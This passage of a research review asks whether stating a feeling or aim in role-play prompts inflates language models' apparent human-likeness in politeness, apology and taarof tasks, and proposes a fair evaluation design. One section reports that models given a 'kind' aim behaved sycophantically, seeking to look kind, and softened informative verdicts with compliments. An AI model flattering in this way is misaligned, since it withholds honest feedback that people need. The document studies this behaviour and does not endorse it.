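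If this is right, some cues in the 74 scenarios that ChatGPT and the students answered mattered much more than others. Deleting "apologetic" from the eight apology scenarios might change the ratings little, at least where the offence is obvious, while deleting "annoyed" from the nine complaints might change them a lot.

A cue could most easily do harm in refusals. ChatGPT's refusals contained more empathy and gratitude than the students', and a cue calling for still more consideration would have made them even less like the students'. The raters might not have objected, since people tend to like considerate replies from chatbots. In that case, the cue would make the model's language less human while its ratings stayed the same or rose.

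Some of these effects may persist in stronger models. A model that is better at inferring feelings should need less help to see that the caller is annoyed, but any trained reluctance to sound annoyed could remain however well the model understands her. Running the complaint scenarios on a current model with and without their last line would show whether that reluctance remains.

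## How do people respond when told what to feel or aim for, and do models respond alike?

Because inflation is a model's gain from a cue minus people's gain, half of the evidence has to come from people.

No published experiment seems to have given people the same role card with and without a stated feeling. The nearest substitutes are tests in which linguists added other details to a scenario, and an experiment in which psychologists told people what a speaker was trying to achieve. Researchers have since given the psychologists' experiment to language models.

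### Richer scenarios for people

Billmyer and Varghese (2000), in *Investigating Instrument-based Pragmatic Variability*, elicited requests from native and non-native speakers of English to compare plain DCT scenarios with versions containing more social and contextual information.

Such a change might affect several parts of a request. In "Could you possibly lend me your notes? I was ill on Monday", the core is a question about the hearer's ability, which is the request strategy. "Possibly" softens the core from within (internal modification), and the remark about being ill supports the request from outside the core (external modification).

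Billmyer and Varghese found that the richer scenarios led both native and non-native speakers to make significantly longer requests, with more supporting material around the core request. The request strategy and the amount of internal modification did not change.

If apologies work the same way, a cue would rarely change whether people apologise to the caller, but it might make them add an explanation or an offer to bring the notes. The cue would then seem to help people if researchers counted apology strategies, but not if they checked only for an apology.

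A later study, *Does Interlanguage Pragmatic Measure Enhancement Change the Data Pattern?* (Mohammad Hosseinpur, Lowni and Lowni, 2022), used the same enriched scenarios and found almost the reverse. The researchers recorded the requests of 30 Iranian learners of English in class, then gave them four plain and four enriched scenarios, once aloud and once in writing. The enriched scenarios described the physical setting, the participants and their status, and the purpose and goal.

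| Source of the requests | Direct ("Give me...") | Conventionally indirect ("Could you...") | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, plain | 24.1% | 74.1% | 1.9% |
| Written, enriched | 38.9% | 49.1% | 12.0% |
| Spoken, plain | 20.4% | 75.9% | 3.7% |
| Spoken, enriched | 46.3% | 39.8% | 13.9% |
| Real requests in class | 44.4% | 35.2% | 20.4% |

Here the extra information did change the learners' strategy, and it brought them closer to how they spoke in class. It also made them elaborate less. Common external modifiers, such as reasons and thanks, fell from 225 to 170 in writing and from 222 to 130 in speech.

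The order of the tasks may explain part of this. The learners did the plain written scenarios first and the enriched ones straight afterwards, and the spoken versions seem to have followed the same order. Someone who has just made a careful request may well be blunter the second time. The comparison with class is also loose, because the real requests matched the scenarios in status and imposition but concerned different things. (The table's percentages come from 108 requests per row, which fits 27 learners making four requests each, not 30.)

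The interviews are more useful here than the percentages. Of the ten learners interviewed after the tests, several had found the plain scenarios confusing. One recalled, "I did not know if I were on the right track." They found the enriched scenarios clearer and answered them with more confidence.

These learners often couldn't guess what the test wanted, which weakens the defence that a model needs a cue because it may not know what the test wants, while people can guess. A clearer prompt might help people too, which would reduce inflation, although native speakers reading a short scenario in their own language would probably benefit less.

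Researchers rarely check such things before using a DCT. In *Reconsidering the development of the discourse completion test in interlanguage pragmatics*, Labben notes that they tend to reuse existing versions to keep results comparable, and argues that a DCT should be developed as rigorously as other language tests. By that standard, someone should have tried the library scenario on people with and without its last line before treating it as equivalent to the original.

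### The choice to say nothing

People can also respond to a situation by saying nothing. If the neighbours play loud music, you might complain, or you might put in earplugs. Bonikowska (1988), in *The Choice of Opting Out*, proposed that pragmatic research should cover this decision not to perform a speech act. Huang and Lu dropped four of their disagreement scenarios because of the same choice.

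A stated attitude can remove this choice. Chen and colleagues' template asked for a dialogue, so the neighbours had to talk with or without the cue. Without it, a writer could still have had them chat about the weather and never mention the music, which is hardly possible when one of them must sound annoyed.

This can produce parity that the inflation formula doesn't detect. Suppose that without a cue, 70% of people would complain about the music and 95% of a model's dialogues would contain a complaint. With the cue "as if you feel annoyed", both figures rise to 100%. The model has gained 5 points and people have gained 30, so inflation is −25 points. Yet the cue has hidden the model's tendency to complain when many people wouldn't.

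### Telling people what the speaker wants

In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) used a scenario in which Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how it was. The scenario shows Ann's real opinion on a scale from zero to three hearts and gives her one of three aims: to make Bob feel good "but not necessarily give informative feedback", to give accurate feedback but not necessarily make him feel good, or to do both.

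The 202 participants each read 12 such scenarios, one for every combination of aim and rating. They chose what Ann would say from eight possible replies, using one menu with "It was" and "It wasn't" and another with "terrible", "bad", "good" and "amazing".

As Yoon and colleagues predicted, people turned to phrases like "It wasn't terrible" when the poem was bad and Ann aimed to be both informative and kind. The tendency to use more negation for worse work was stronger with both aims than with the informative aim alone (an estimated difference of 1.33, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.69) or the kind aim alone (0.50, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.92). These figures are in a statistical model's units and don't convert directly to percentages.

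To explain the choices, Yoon and colleagues built a mathematical model in which Ann gives each phrase a value and tends to choose phrases with higher values:

Value = (w₁ × information) + (w₂ × kindness) + (w₃ × self-presentation) − cost of extra words

Information is the logarithm of the probability that Bob will work out Ann's true rating from the phrase. Kindness is the average number of hearts he will think she gave him. Self-presentation is the logarithm of the probability that he will credit her with a particular balance of honesty and kindness. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ show how much each consideration matters to her.

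If the work was bad, saying "It was terrible" is informative but unkind, while "It was amazing" is kind but uninformative. "It wasn't terrible" is neither very informative nor very kind, but it suggests that Ann cares about both. People strongly preferred such phrases when the work was truly bad, and only the version of the model with all three considerations (being informative, being kind and appearing to care about both) reproduced that preference.

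The researchers then estimated the weights that best fit people's choices under each aim. The last column shows the impression Ann wants to make, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative).

| Stated aim | Information | Kindness | Self-presentation | Impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

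People followed the instructions, since kindness had its highest weight when Ann was supposed to be kind. But self-presentation had the largest weight in every row of the table, even though the instructions never mentioned it, so people seem to have added an aim of their own. The weights are reliable only if the mathematical model is roughly right, though it fit the data at least 50,000 times better than the next best version.

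### Language models with the same aims

In *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models* (2025), Zhao and Hawkins gave this task to 11 language models. They used 13 settings, from poems to concerts, and collected 30 answers per model for each scenario. They also added a condition with no stated aim.

They tried two ways of prompting. One presented the scenarios as they were. The other gave the speaker a persona that varied in race, gender, home city, experience and occupation, because the original participants had been a varied group. A longer version of the study, *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, reports these results for a selection of the models:

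| Model | Match without persona | Match with persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The match is measured by Spearman correlation, which compares the order in which people and a model favoured the replies. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Llama 3.3 had the smallest average error in the probabilities themselves, so there is as much reason to call it the most human-like of the group as there is to call GPT-4o that.

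The larger models generally came fairly close to people, and the smallest often couldn't do the task at all. The personas made no real difference. A persona had greatly changed GPT-4.5's results in the Turing test, but that one specified a way of talking, whereas knowing that a speaker comes from Boston doesn't help anyone decide what to call a bad poem.

When the work deserved no hearts and the speaker had both aims, Llama 3.3 preferred "It wasn't terrible", as people did. The models differed from people in two other ways.

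First, the models nearly always chose the same reply to a given combination of setting, rating and aim, whereas people's choices varied. This comparison is a little unfair because each person saw each combination of rating and aim only once. The human variety therefore comes from differences between people, and any one person might have been as consistent as a model. Still, 30 answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from 30 people.

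The other departure is that when the aim was to be informative and the performance was poor, people often bluntly chose "It was bad", while the models sometimes kept to softer phrases. Zhao and Hawkins conclude that models matched people less well when the aim was purely informative, but this depends on the measure. Under that aim, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a correlation of only 0.46 with people on Pearson's measure, which takes account of how large each probability is. On Spearman's measure it scored 0.86, better than under either of the other aims. It apparently ranked the replies much as people did but gave too much probability to the wrong ones. GPT-4o did well on both measures.

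### Do models overreact to a stated aim?

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and estimated the same weights from their answers. The stated aims generally moved the models in the expected directions, but the effects were "much more pronounced for models than for humans".

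Among people, the value for the impression that the speaker wanted to make ranged only from 0.36 to 0.49 across the three aims. Among the models, it rose sharply under the informative aim and fell sharply under the kind one. The kind aim also gave people their highest weight on kindness and their lowest on self-presentation, but it increased the models' weight on self-presentation. Murthy and colleagues interpret this increase as a sign of sycophancy, with the models trying to look kind more than to be kind.

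If models generally respond to cues this way, the same cue will change a model's answer more than a person's. That won't necessarily inflate the model's score, because a model that changes its answer too much may score lower.

The models, however, were given a somewhat stronger instruction than the people. Yoon and colleagues asked people to make Bob feel good but "not necessarily" to inform him. Murthy and colleagues told the models to make someone feel good "rather than" give informative feedback, which leaves less room for honesty. They also used one to five stars instead of zero to three hearts, and took the human results from the earlier experiment. Some of the models' stronger reaction may be due to the stronger instruction.

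### When people and models write their own replies

People don't normally choose feedback from two menus, so Zhao and Hawkins had 156 people write their own replies to the same scenarios, four each, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 do the same. Each group produced 624 replies. One person given both aims for a poem worth no hearts wrote, "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." Under the same conditions, a model praised the effort and potential, then suggested work on rhythm and flow.

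The phrases from the menus were uncommon in the replies. Only 35 of the 1,248 replies used a negated phrase such as "wasn't terrible", so a model could match people's choices on the first task and still write quite differently from them.

Another 156 people compared the replies and preferred the model's to the human one in 66% of cases. The figure was 72% when the stated aim was to be informative and 58.3%, the lowest of the four conditions, when no aim was stated.

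This is the closest available thing to a measurement of inflation, since people and models both wrote with and without a stated aim. Each percentage compares models with people, and the informative aim raised it from 58.3% to 72%, a shift of 13.7 points in the models' favour. If the comparisons were independent and evenly divided among the conditions, the 95% confidence interval for that shift would be about 3 to 24 points. The three stated aims average about 69%, roughly 10 points above the condition without one.

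Other results suggest that the models adapted more visibly to their instructions than people did. Raters also chose between a reply written for the stated aim and one written for a different aim. They picked the right one 65.9% of the time when people had written both and 75% of the time when a model had. A computer program correctly identified the aim from the text alone for about 70% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones, where guessing would give 25%. Part of the difference arises because three models on their least random setting write more uniformly than 156 people, which makes their replies easier to learn to classify.

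So stating the aim helped the models' ratings more than people's, but it is less clear that it made the models look more competent than they were. A person who follows the informative instruction may tell Bob that his poem was bad. A model that follows it less faithfully may soften the same verdict with a compliment, and a rater who prefers the nicer answer will choose the model's. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that raters did sometimes ignore the aim in this way. If so, the models' biggest advantage could be partly due to people following the instruction more faithfully.

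The wording of the replies is a reason for some caution about the ratings. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* found that people hedged less and spoke more directly as the work got better, while the models kept using hedges and indirect language even for good work. A listener might take such praise as weaker than the speaker intended. The raters could see the number of hearts, so they did not need to work out what the speaker really thought.

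### Carrying out an aim and finding one

When people and a model receive the same aim and respond alike, this shows that the model can carry out that aim. GPT-4o did this fairly well. This doesn't show whether it would have chosen the aim itself, and we can't tell whether the people would have either, because Yoon and colleagues never ran their experiment without an aim.

Zhao and Hawkins's extra condition fills part of this gap, but the scenarios give little context. In each, someone who has made or performed something asks a knowledgeable person about it. No other detail indicates whether honesty or comfort matters more, so a wide range of replies is defensible. The library scenario allows fewer acceptable replies, because a speaker who doesn't apologise has made a mistake.

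Small changes to the poem story would make the choice of aim matter in the same way. If Bob asks Ann about his poem five minutes before he recites it in public, he can't rewrite it, and most friends would encourage him. If he asks a month before paying to have it printed, a friend should probably mention the problems. A prompt that tells Ann to make Bob feel good produces encouragement both times, so a model could follow it perfectly and still let Bob pay for the printing without hearing about the problems.

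## How close to humans do models come when no attitude is stated?

When a prompt states neither a feeling nor an aim, the model has to work out from the situation how a person would respond. Researchers have compared models with people on several tests that seem to use such prompts, and most found clear gaps. Chen and colleagues, who gave ChatGPT a cue in every prompt, mostly reported that it did about as well as people. It is unclear whether the cue explains this difference, because some of the prompts that seem uncued do mention feelings, and the tests differ in many other ways.

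### Persian ritual politeness

At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver tells the passenger, "Be my guest this time." He expects the passenger to insist on paying, so it would be a mistake to thank him and get out. The offer is an example of taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people decline things before accepting them, play down compliments and insist on paying.

Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested language models on taarof. They wrote 150 role-play scenarios and had GPT-4 produce two variations of each, for a total of 450. Persian custom calls for taarof in 70% of them. In the rest it would be out of place, as when an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting and offers the CEO some.

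The prompt gives the place, the two roles, a little background and the other person's line, then asks the model for the next turn. It has no separate field for feelings. A few of the backgrounds mention them (in one, you don't like the sandwich your friend has made), but most don't.

GPT-4 judged each reply against the behaviour that the literature on taarof describes. It agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50 replies. The five models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, a small Llama 3, and Dorna, a version of that Llama trained further on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. A third were native speakers of Persian, a third were heritage speakers, who typically learn a language from their family while living abroad, and a third were not Iranian.

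| | Appropriate replies where taarof is expected | Appropriate replies where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who had never learned the custom. Their better results in the last column are less impressive than they look, because someone who accepts every offer will be right whenever accepting is polite.

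An attitudinal cue would not necessarily have helped the non-Iranians. They didn't know that the driver's offer of a free ride is a formality, and a stated feeling doesn't directly supply that knowledge. A passenger told to feel grateful might just accept the ride more warmly. "As if you feel embarrassed to accept" would probably work, but only by giving away most of the answer.

### What else in the prompt matters

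Translating the scenarios into Persian helped every model. On the scenarios that call for taarof, GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, DeepSeek 32 (from 36.6% to 68.6%), Claude 25.2, Llama 12.8, and Dorna 11.

A Persian sentence doesn't reveal how the passenger feels or that they should refuse, so the larger models must have known more about taarof than they showed in English. The translation worked more like a clarification than a hint. Simply naming the country did much less. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues deleted "in Iran" from the English prompts, the three larger models hardly changed, although Llama lost 11.7 points and Dorna lost 4.5. A model can therefore have several quite different uncued scores, and a low one doesn't prove that it needed to hear about feelings. (The people answered only the standard version, so there is no human score to set beside the Persian results.)

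The researchers also tried to teach Llama taarof, then tested it on scenarios kept out of its training. It initially scored 37.2% on the scenarios that call for taarof. Adding 12 examples to the prompt, one for each topic such as gifts or invitations, raised this to 57.6%. Training on examples of good replies raised it to 59.0%. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, raised it the most, to 79.5%.

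That is close to the native speakers' 81.8%, though they had answered a different selection of scenarios. Llama also improved where taarof was out of place, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. The gain from the 12 examples is harder to interpret. Gohari Sadr and colleagues think the examples activated knowledge the model already had, but a model could also learn from a single example that guests should first decline food, and apply this rule to another scenario where a guest is offered sweets.

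The result also depends heavily on what the researchers measure. An automatic politeness classifier labelled 84.5% of Llama's replies polite or somewhat polite, but where taarof was expected, only 41.7% of its replies followed the custom. "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some" is a polite reply to a colleague who offers to share their lunch, but it is wrong in this test. From politeness ratings alone, the researchers might have concluded that Llama had few problems.

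The models gave some of the correct replies for the wrong reason. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in someone's gender, GPT-4o behaved appropriately 43.6% of the time towards women and 30.9% towards men. Claude showed a similar difference. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o declined on the grounds that the man customarily pays. Taarof requires a friend of either sex to insist on paying. Some of the non-Iranians gave the same reason as GPT-4o, which is another way the models resembled people unfamiliar with taarof.

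### Sympathy in Korean

A Korean test from 2025 gives participants more cues than it seems to. Researchers gave 40 Korean speakers and a dozen models a 12-item multiple-choice DCT, and each model took it 40 times. In one item, an acquaintance complains that after six months of English lessons he still can't introduce himself. The participant chooses one of four replies or writes another.

The instructions describe the task as a survey about expressing empathy, and the items state how the other person feels. The acquaintance, for example, is described as sad and frustrated. People and models both received this information, so they didn't have to infer the feelings, only decide how much sympathy to show.

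Most of the models chose the longest and most effusive reply more often than people did. The Korean speakers preferred longer replies when talking to a parent or child and shorter ones with close friends, while the models' choices depended less on the relationship. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest to people's choices, with a Spearman correlation of 0.52. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.12, lower than that of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (0.29), which resembled people more because it tended to choose short replies. Neither larger size nor additional training in Korean reliably improved the match.

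In the multiple-choice test, a model could have chosen the longest of the four replies for its familiar style or its position rather than its length, since it was the only reply written by a model and always came last. But when the researchers had models and people write their own sympathetic replies, the models averaged 40.8 words and the people 7.6, so the models' wordiness was not just a result of the options offered.

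This test suggests that a large gap between models and humans can remain even when the models are given a cue. The cue indicated that the acquaintance was upset, but the models still misjudged how much to say to someone they barely knew.

### Requests in Japanese

Yijun Chen, Peng Yue and Henry Davidge compared Japanese requests by native speakers with requests by Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o in a 2025 article in *Discover Education*. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the article by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that Gemini's rate of using names, titles and other forms of address was about 65 percentage points higher than that of the native speakers, who mostly left them out. DeepSeek used them about as rarely as the native speakers did. Both models were more likely than the native speakers to make a request by hinting.

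Native speakers also used dialect and dropped particles or whole verbs. They might ask about a missing report with just "repōto wa?" (roughly, "The report?"). The models kept to complete sentences in standard Japanese.

The summary says that some of GPT-4o's results depended on which prompt it received but doesn't give the prompts' wording, so the study can't be counted as evidence about uncued prompts. Some of the difference may also be between speech and writing, since a person imagining a conversation is more likely to drop a verb than someone composing a message. Emails would avoid that problem. *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* describes a test based on Japanese emails from six kinds of status relationship, which examines honorifics and the purpose of each part of the email.

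### Apologies in English

The English test closest to the library scenario is also one of the oldest. Lee and Cook (2024), in *Exploring the potential of AI for pragmatics instruction*, gave ChatGPT 144 DCT items that called for an apology, a request or a refusal. They varied social distance, power and imposition but not attitude, though individual items may have mentioned a feeling.

ChatGPT did worst on apologies. Its apologies were significantly shorter than its requests and refusals and used fewer strategies, and raters scored them lower for appropriateness, politeness and language. ChatGPT did adapt somewhat to the situation, writing longer answers and using more strategies when the imposition was greater.

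These results suggest that even a polite chatbot may gain more than a little from the word "apologetic". A model may readily say sorry and then stop, but each further strategy in Scher and Darley's experiment improved the apology. If the cue prompted ChatGPT to also offer to bring the notes tomorrow, it could have raised the ratings of the apology scenarios considerably.

But apologies may be harder. The Chinese learners in Huang and Lu's experiment also scored lowest on apologies, and nobody had told them how to feel either. Lee and Cook report differences between ChatGPT's own speech acts, so they don't show how far it was from people on any of them. If people's apologies on the same items were also worse than their requests, the gap between ChatGPT and people could be small for all three acts.

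### Imitating family phone calls

Tantucci and Sparvoli gave ChatGPT an unusual amount of help when they compared it with recorded calls between Chinese family members. They told it the speakers' age group and gender, uploaded the conversations (240 turns from each of five calls), and asked for "an alternative set of conversations". The prompt didn't state any feelings, but the transcripts showed how these families sounded when they were worried or impatient.

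ChatGPT imitated some habits of human conversation well. For example, its speakers reused part of what the other speaker had just said and changed the rest, as people often do. The clearest difference was that directives made up 19.2% of ChatGPT's turns but only 3.8% of the turns in the real calls.

| Type of directive | Real calls | ChatGPT's calls |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 16 | 2 |
| Refusals and requests for clarification or reassurance | 10 | 0 |
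| Recommendations | 5 | 32 |
| Telling someone not to do something | 8 | 13 |
| Giving permission | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 45 | 49 |

Speakers in ChatGPT's family conversations made promises or offers far more often than real families did, with 37 in 255 turns compared with four in 1,200. In one of ChatGPT's conversations, a father tells his daughter to relax more and she promises to try. In one real call, a mother asks her daughter to write someone a letter when she has time, and the daughter replies that she has no time at all. Her father points out that a letter takes her ten minutes, and her mother eventually agrees that it can wait until the holidays.

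Tantucci and Sparvoli call the result stereotypical. Each of ChatGPT's exchanges is plausible, but few speakers argue, refuse or lose track of the conversation. An instruction to make the daughter sound irritated might have produced an argument. But ChatGPT had already been given examples of such friction, so it didn't lack information about how a daughter might feel.

The comparison is also harder on ChatGPT than most role-play tests are. The families talked about real letters, parcels and relatives, whereas ChatGPT had to invent both sides of every call. People asked to make up a phone call between a father and daughter might well produce some of the same clichés.

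### Replies that get worse

Long conversations may create problems that don't show up in a short test. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, used an exercise from a company that makes communication training software, in which a learner negotiates with a character whose lines the company has scripted. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 on 90 similar exercises and had it write its own replies for the character. Over 23 turns, 38 people compared these replies with the scripted ones.

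The model's prompt contained the scenario's background (including the characters' roles), the conversation so far, and the next line of the script. It didn't list an attitude separately, but a role description in a negotiation exercise could easily include one, such as a manager's reluctance to spend money.

Ratings of the scripted replies rose as the conversation went on, while the model's ratings fell. On a five-point scale of overall quality, the gap shifted in the script's favour by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.6 points between the first turn and the last. Ratings for naturalness and fit with the context followed the same pattern. The model made better use of the background information at first but gradually lost this advantage.

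The design may exaggerate the decline. The learner's lines came from the company's script and fitted the scripted replies, so a model that took the negotiation in a different direction would soon seem out of place. One set of people also rated the first 12 turns and another rated the last 11. When raters chose the better reply, most preferred the script in 20 of the 23 turns, but their preference showed no significant trend over time (p = 0.504). However, Lu and colleagues again found a widening gap when they extended the experiment to further scenarios with another language model as the judge.

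At 0.029 points per turn, the gap would change by only about 0.15 points over a six-turn dialogue like those Chen and colleagues collected, and their raters could easily have missed so small a change. The human standard was also higher here, because the company designed its script as a model of good practice, while the British students wrote their dialogues as volunteers.

### Is the missing cue to blame?

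In these experiments, models didn't always resemble people when given a cue, or always fall short without one. In the Korean test, the models were told the other person's feelings and still differed from people. Raters preferred the models' feedback to people's even when Zhao and Hawkins stated no aim, although *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* showed that the wording differed.

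We also can't estimate the cue's effect by comparing the parity Chen and colleagues found with the gaps in taarof or family phone calls. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT write short English dialogues, which students rated by their own standards. The other studies differed in language, length, model and human standard. Deleting "as if you feel apologetic" from the library prompt would remove the cue while keeping all of these the same.

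The gaps probably have different causes, and some are more likely than others to have closed. The newest models in these experiments date from early 2025, and no results for 2026 models on the same tests seem to be available. The taarof gap may well have narrowed, since the larger models were already capable of more than their English responses showed, and a small one came close to native speakers after training on 532 examples. Excessive sympathy may be more persistent because people often like it, which gives developers less reason to train it away. Even fairly recent chatbots still follow a template when they comfort someone.

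## How should an evaluator design a fair comparison?

Before writing any prompts, an evaluator has to decide what claim the results should support. The evaluator needs different prompts to test whether a model can express a given attitude, whether it can work out the right attitude itself, and whether it would make a good practice partner.

| Claim | What the prompt should contain | What to measure |
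|---|---|---|
| The model can voice a given attitude | The library scenario and both people's feelings | Whether the dialogue conveys those feelings in suitable words |
| The model can find the right attitude | The library scenario only | Whether the speaker sees that an apology is due, and how much of one |
| The model works as a practice partner | The caller's role, plus her mood at the start if a teacher would set it | Whether the caller reacts sensibly to a real learner, and whether the learner improves |

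Telling the model which attitude to adopt is fair when testing how well it can voice an attitude, and often when testing it as a practice partner, since a teacher may want an annoyed caller. It is a problem only when a researcher supplies this cue and then concludes that the model worked out the attitude by itself.

The evaluator also has to decide whether "close to humans" means as good as people or similar to them. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, call these human-level and human-like performance. A model that wrote the same excellent apology 30 times would be human-level but not human-like, because 30 people would write 30 different apologies, a few of them poor. To test for human-like performance, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the full distribution of answers, with similar numbers of samples from the model and from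 people.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing language models. About a fifth of the benchmark papers did not define the ability they were testing. In most of the others, the ability had several parts, as pragmatic competence does. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each part separately.

The design below tests whether a model can find the right attitude, because that is the claim a cue can inflate.

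### Four versions of the last line

The core of the study gives the library scenario to a model and to people, with and without the attitudinal cue. Crossing speaker with cue in this way is called a factorial design, and it produces the four scores needed to calculate inflation, the model's gain from the cue minus people's gain. Two further versions of the last line help to explain any inflation. The scores in this table are invented ratings of appropriateness out of five:

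| Last line of the prompt | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Placebo: "as if you are sitting and as if the classmate's friend is standing" | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Matching cue: "as if you feel apologetic and as if the classmate's friend feels annoyed" | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Mismatched cue: "as if you feel indifferent and as if the classmate's friend feels annoyed" | 2.2 | 3.4 |

The placebo has the same length and structure as the cue but mentions no feelings. The first and third rows repeat the earlier example, in which inflation was 0.7. With the placebo as the starting point, inflation is (4.2 − 3.5) − (4.2 − 4.1) = 0.6. The content of the cue accounts for 0.6 points, and the presence of an extra line accounts for the other 0.1. Posture is a safer placebo than an unrelated feeling such as sleepiness, but it doesn't control for the effect of mentioning any feeling. A study with room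 for another condition could include both placebos.

A mismatched cue tests whether the model follows the cue or the situation. If the cue calls for coldness towards someone who has waited an hour, a model that responds coldly is taking its attitude from the prompt. A model that apologises warmly anyway is either responding to the situation or apologising out of habit.

Raters need separate questions about whether the speaker in these dialogues seems indifferent and whether the speaker behaves acceptably. People often apologise for things they don't much care about, so a skilful writer might have an indifferent speaker say "Oh, sorry about that" and change the subject slightly too soon. A low rating for behaviour alone wouldn't show incompetence, since the writer was practically told to make the speaker behave badly. In the table, the mismatched cue lowers the model's score by 1.2 points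 and people's by only 0.7, which would suggest that the cue influences the model more.

An evaluator could also try the cue without the offence. The idea comes from a famous test of common sense that *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) uses as a case study. The test includes the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small" and asks what is too small. When researchers cut off the first half of such sentences, the question should have been unanswerable, but models still did better than chance, so they must have been relying partly on associations between words. The equivalent here would be a prompt that says only that a classmate's friend calls in the evening, followed by the matching cue. If a model's apology is just as good as before, the cue was enough to produce it. People should get this version too, since they can also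 invent an offence to apologise for.

Finally, the general instruction to write what two real people would say could serve as a further condition.

### Preparing the prompts

The scenarios should be new. Ivanova advises against well-known test items and lightly edited versions of them, because the model may have learned the answers in training. The library scenario has been in print for years, so a new study would need different situations of the same kind, such as forgetting to feed a neighbour's cat. Some scenarios should call for a complaint or a refusal, and some should give the speaker nothing to apologise for, because otherwise a model that always apologises will score very well.

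Researchers shouldn't decide alone what each situation calls for. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to judge 270 items from nine published benchmarks, most of them about social or moral matters. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. That benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but most people found it fairly supportive, so a model could lose points on such a test for agreeing with people.

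A pilot study can establish what people expect in each scenario, and it should also test the prompts on both people and models. Ivanova recommends trying the exact wording of a test on people if no one has done so already. Chen and colleagues adjusted their template with ChatGPT only. It would be fairer to revise the prompts for the same number of rounds with models and with people, using scenarios that don't appear in the main study. The pilot participants should also explain what they thought the task was. Some disagreement about the library call is about what the speaker owes the caller, but some may come from people reading the instructions differently, and only the explanations can distinguish the two.

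After the pilot, the researchers should fix the prompts, the scoring rules and the main analysis, and publish them before collecting any data. The plan should name one main result, here the inflation in appropriateness ratings. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) is a useful model. Its analysis crosses two features of how people use chatbots and includes their interaction. It also separates a short list of main tests from the exploratory ones and corrects the main tests for multiple comparisons.

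The result should not depend on a single wording of the cue. "As if you feel apologetic" could have three or four paraphrases, such as "you feel bad about what happened", and each of the other lines should have the same number. The study should then report the average and range of scores across the wordings, not just the score for the best one.

An evaluator should test several models and choose them in advance. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) shows how much the choice can matter. People and models formed the plurals of invented words in four languages. When the analysis included BERT, an old model that failed almost completely, people did significantly better than models overall. Without BERT, models generally did better than people in English and Spanish but not in Greek or Catalan.

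The researchers also need to record the settings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recommends recording every prompt, model version and parameter setting. Ivanova recommends recording the date as well, because companies update their models without keeping the old ones available. For current models, one of the most important settings is how long the model may reason before answering. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can fail a problem but solve it when allowed to reason for longer. In a role-play test, a model might miss the caller's annoyance under a short reasoning limit and notice it under a longer one.

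### The people in the comparison

Researchers often say little about how they obtained human scores. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images. Only 49 contained a human baseline, one stated a time limit for participants, and one gave the screen resolution. In a role-play test, the equivalent details include how long people had, whether they could revise their answers, and whether they saw the last line of the prompt. One more sentence about that line in the ChatGPT study would have prevented the dispute over it.

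*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, lists details worth reporting for any human baseline: the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Resources matter more now because a participant working at home can ask a chatbot to write the apology.

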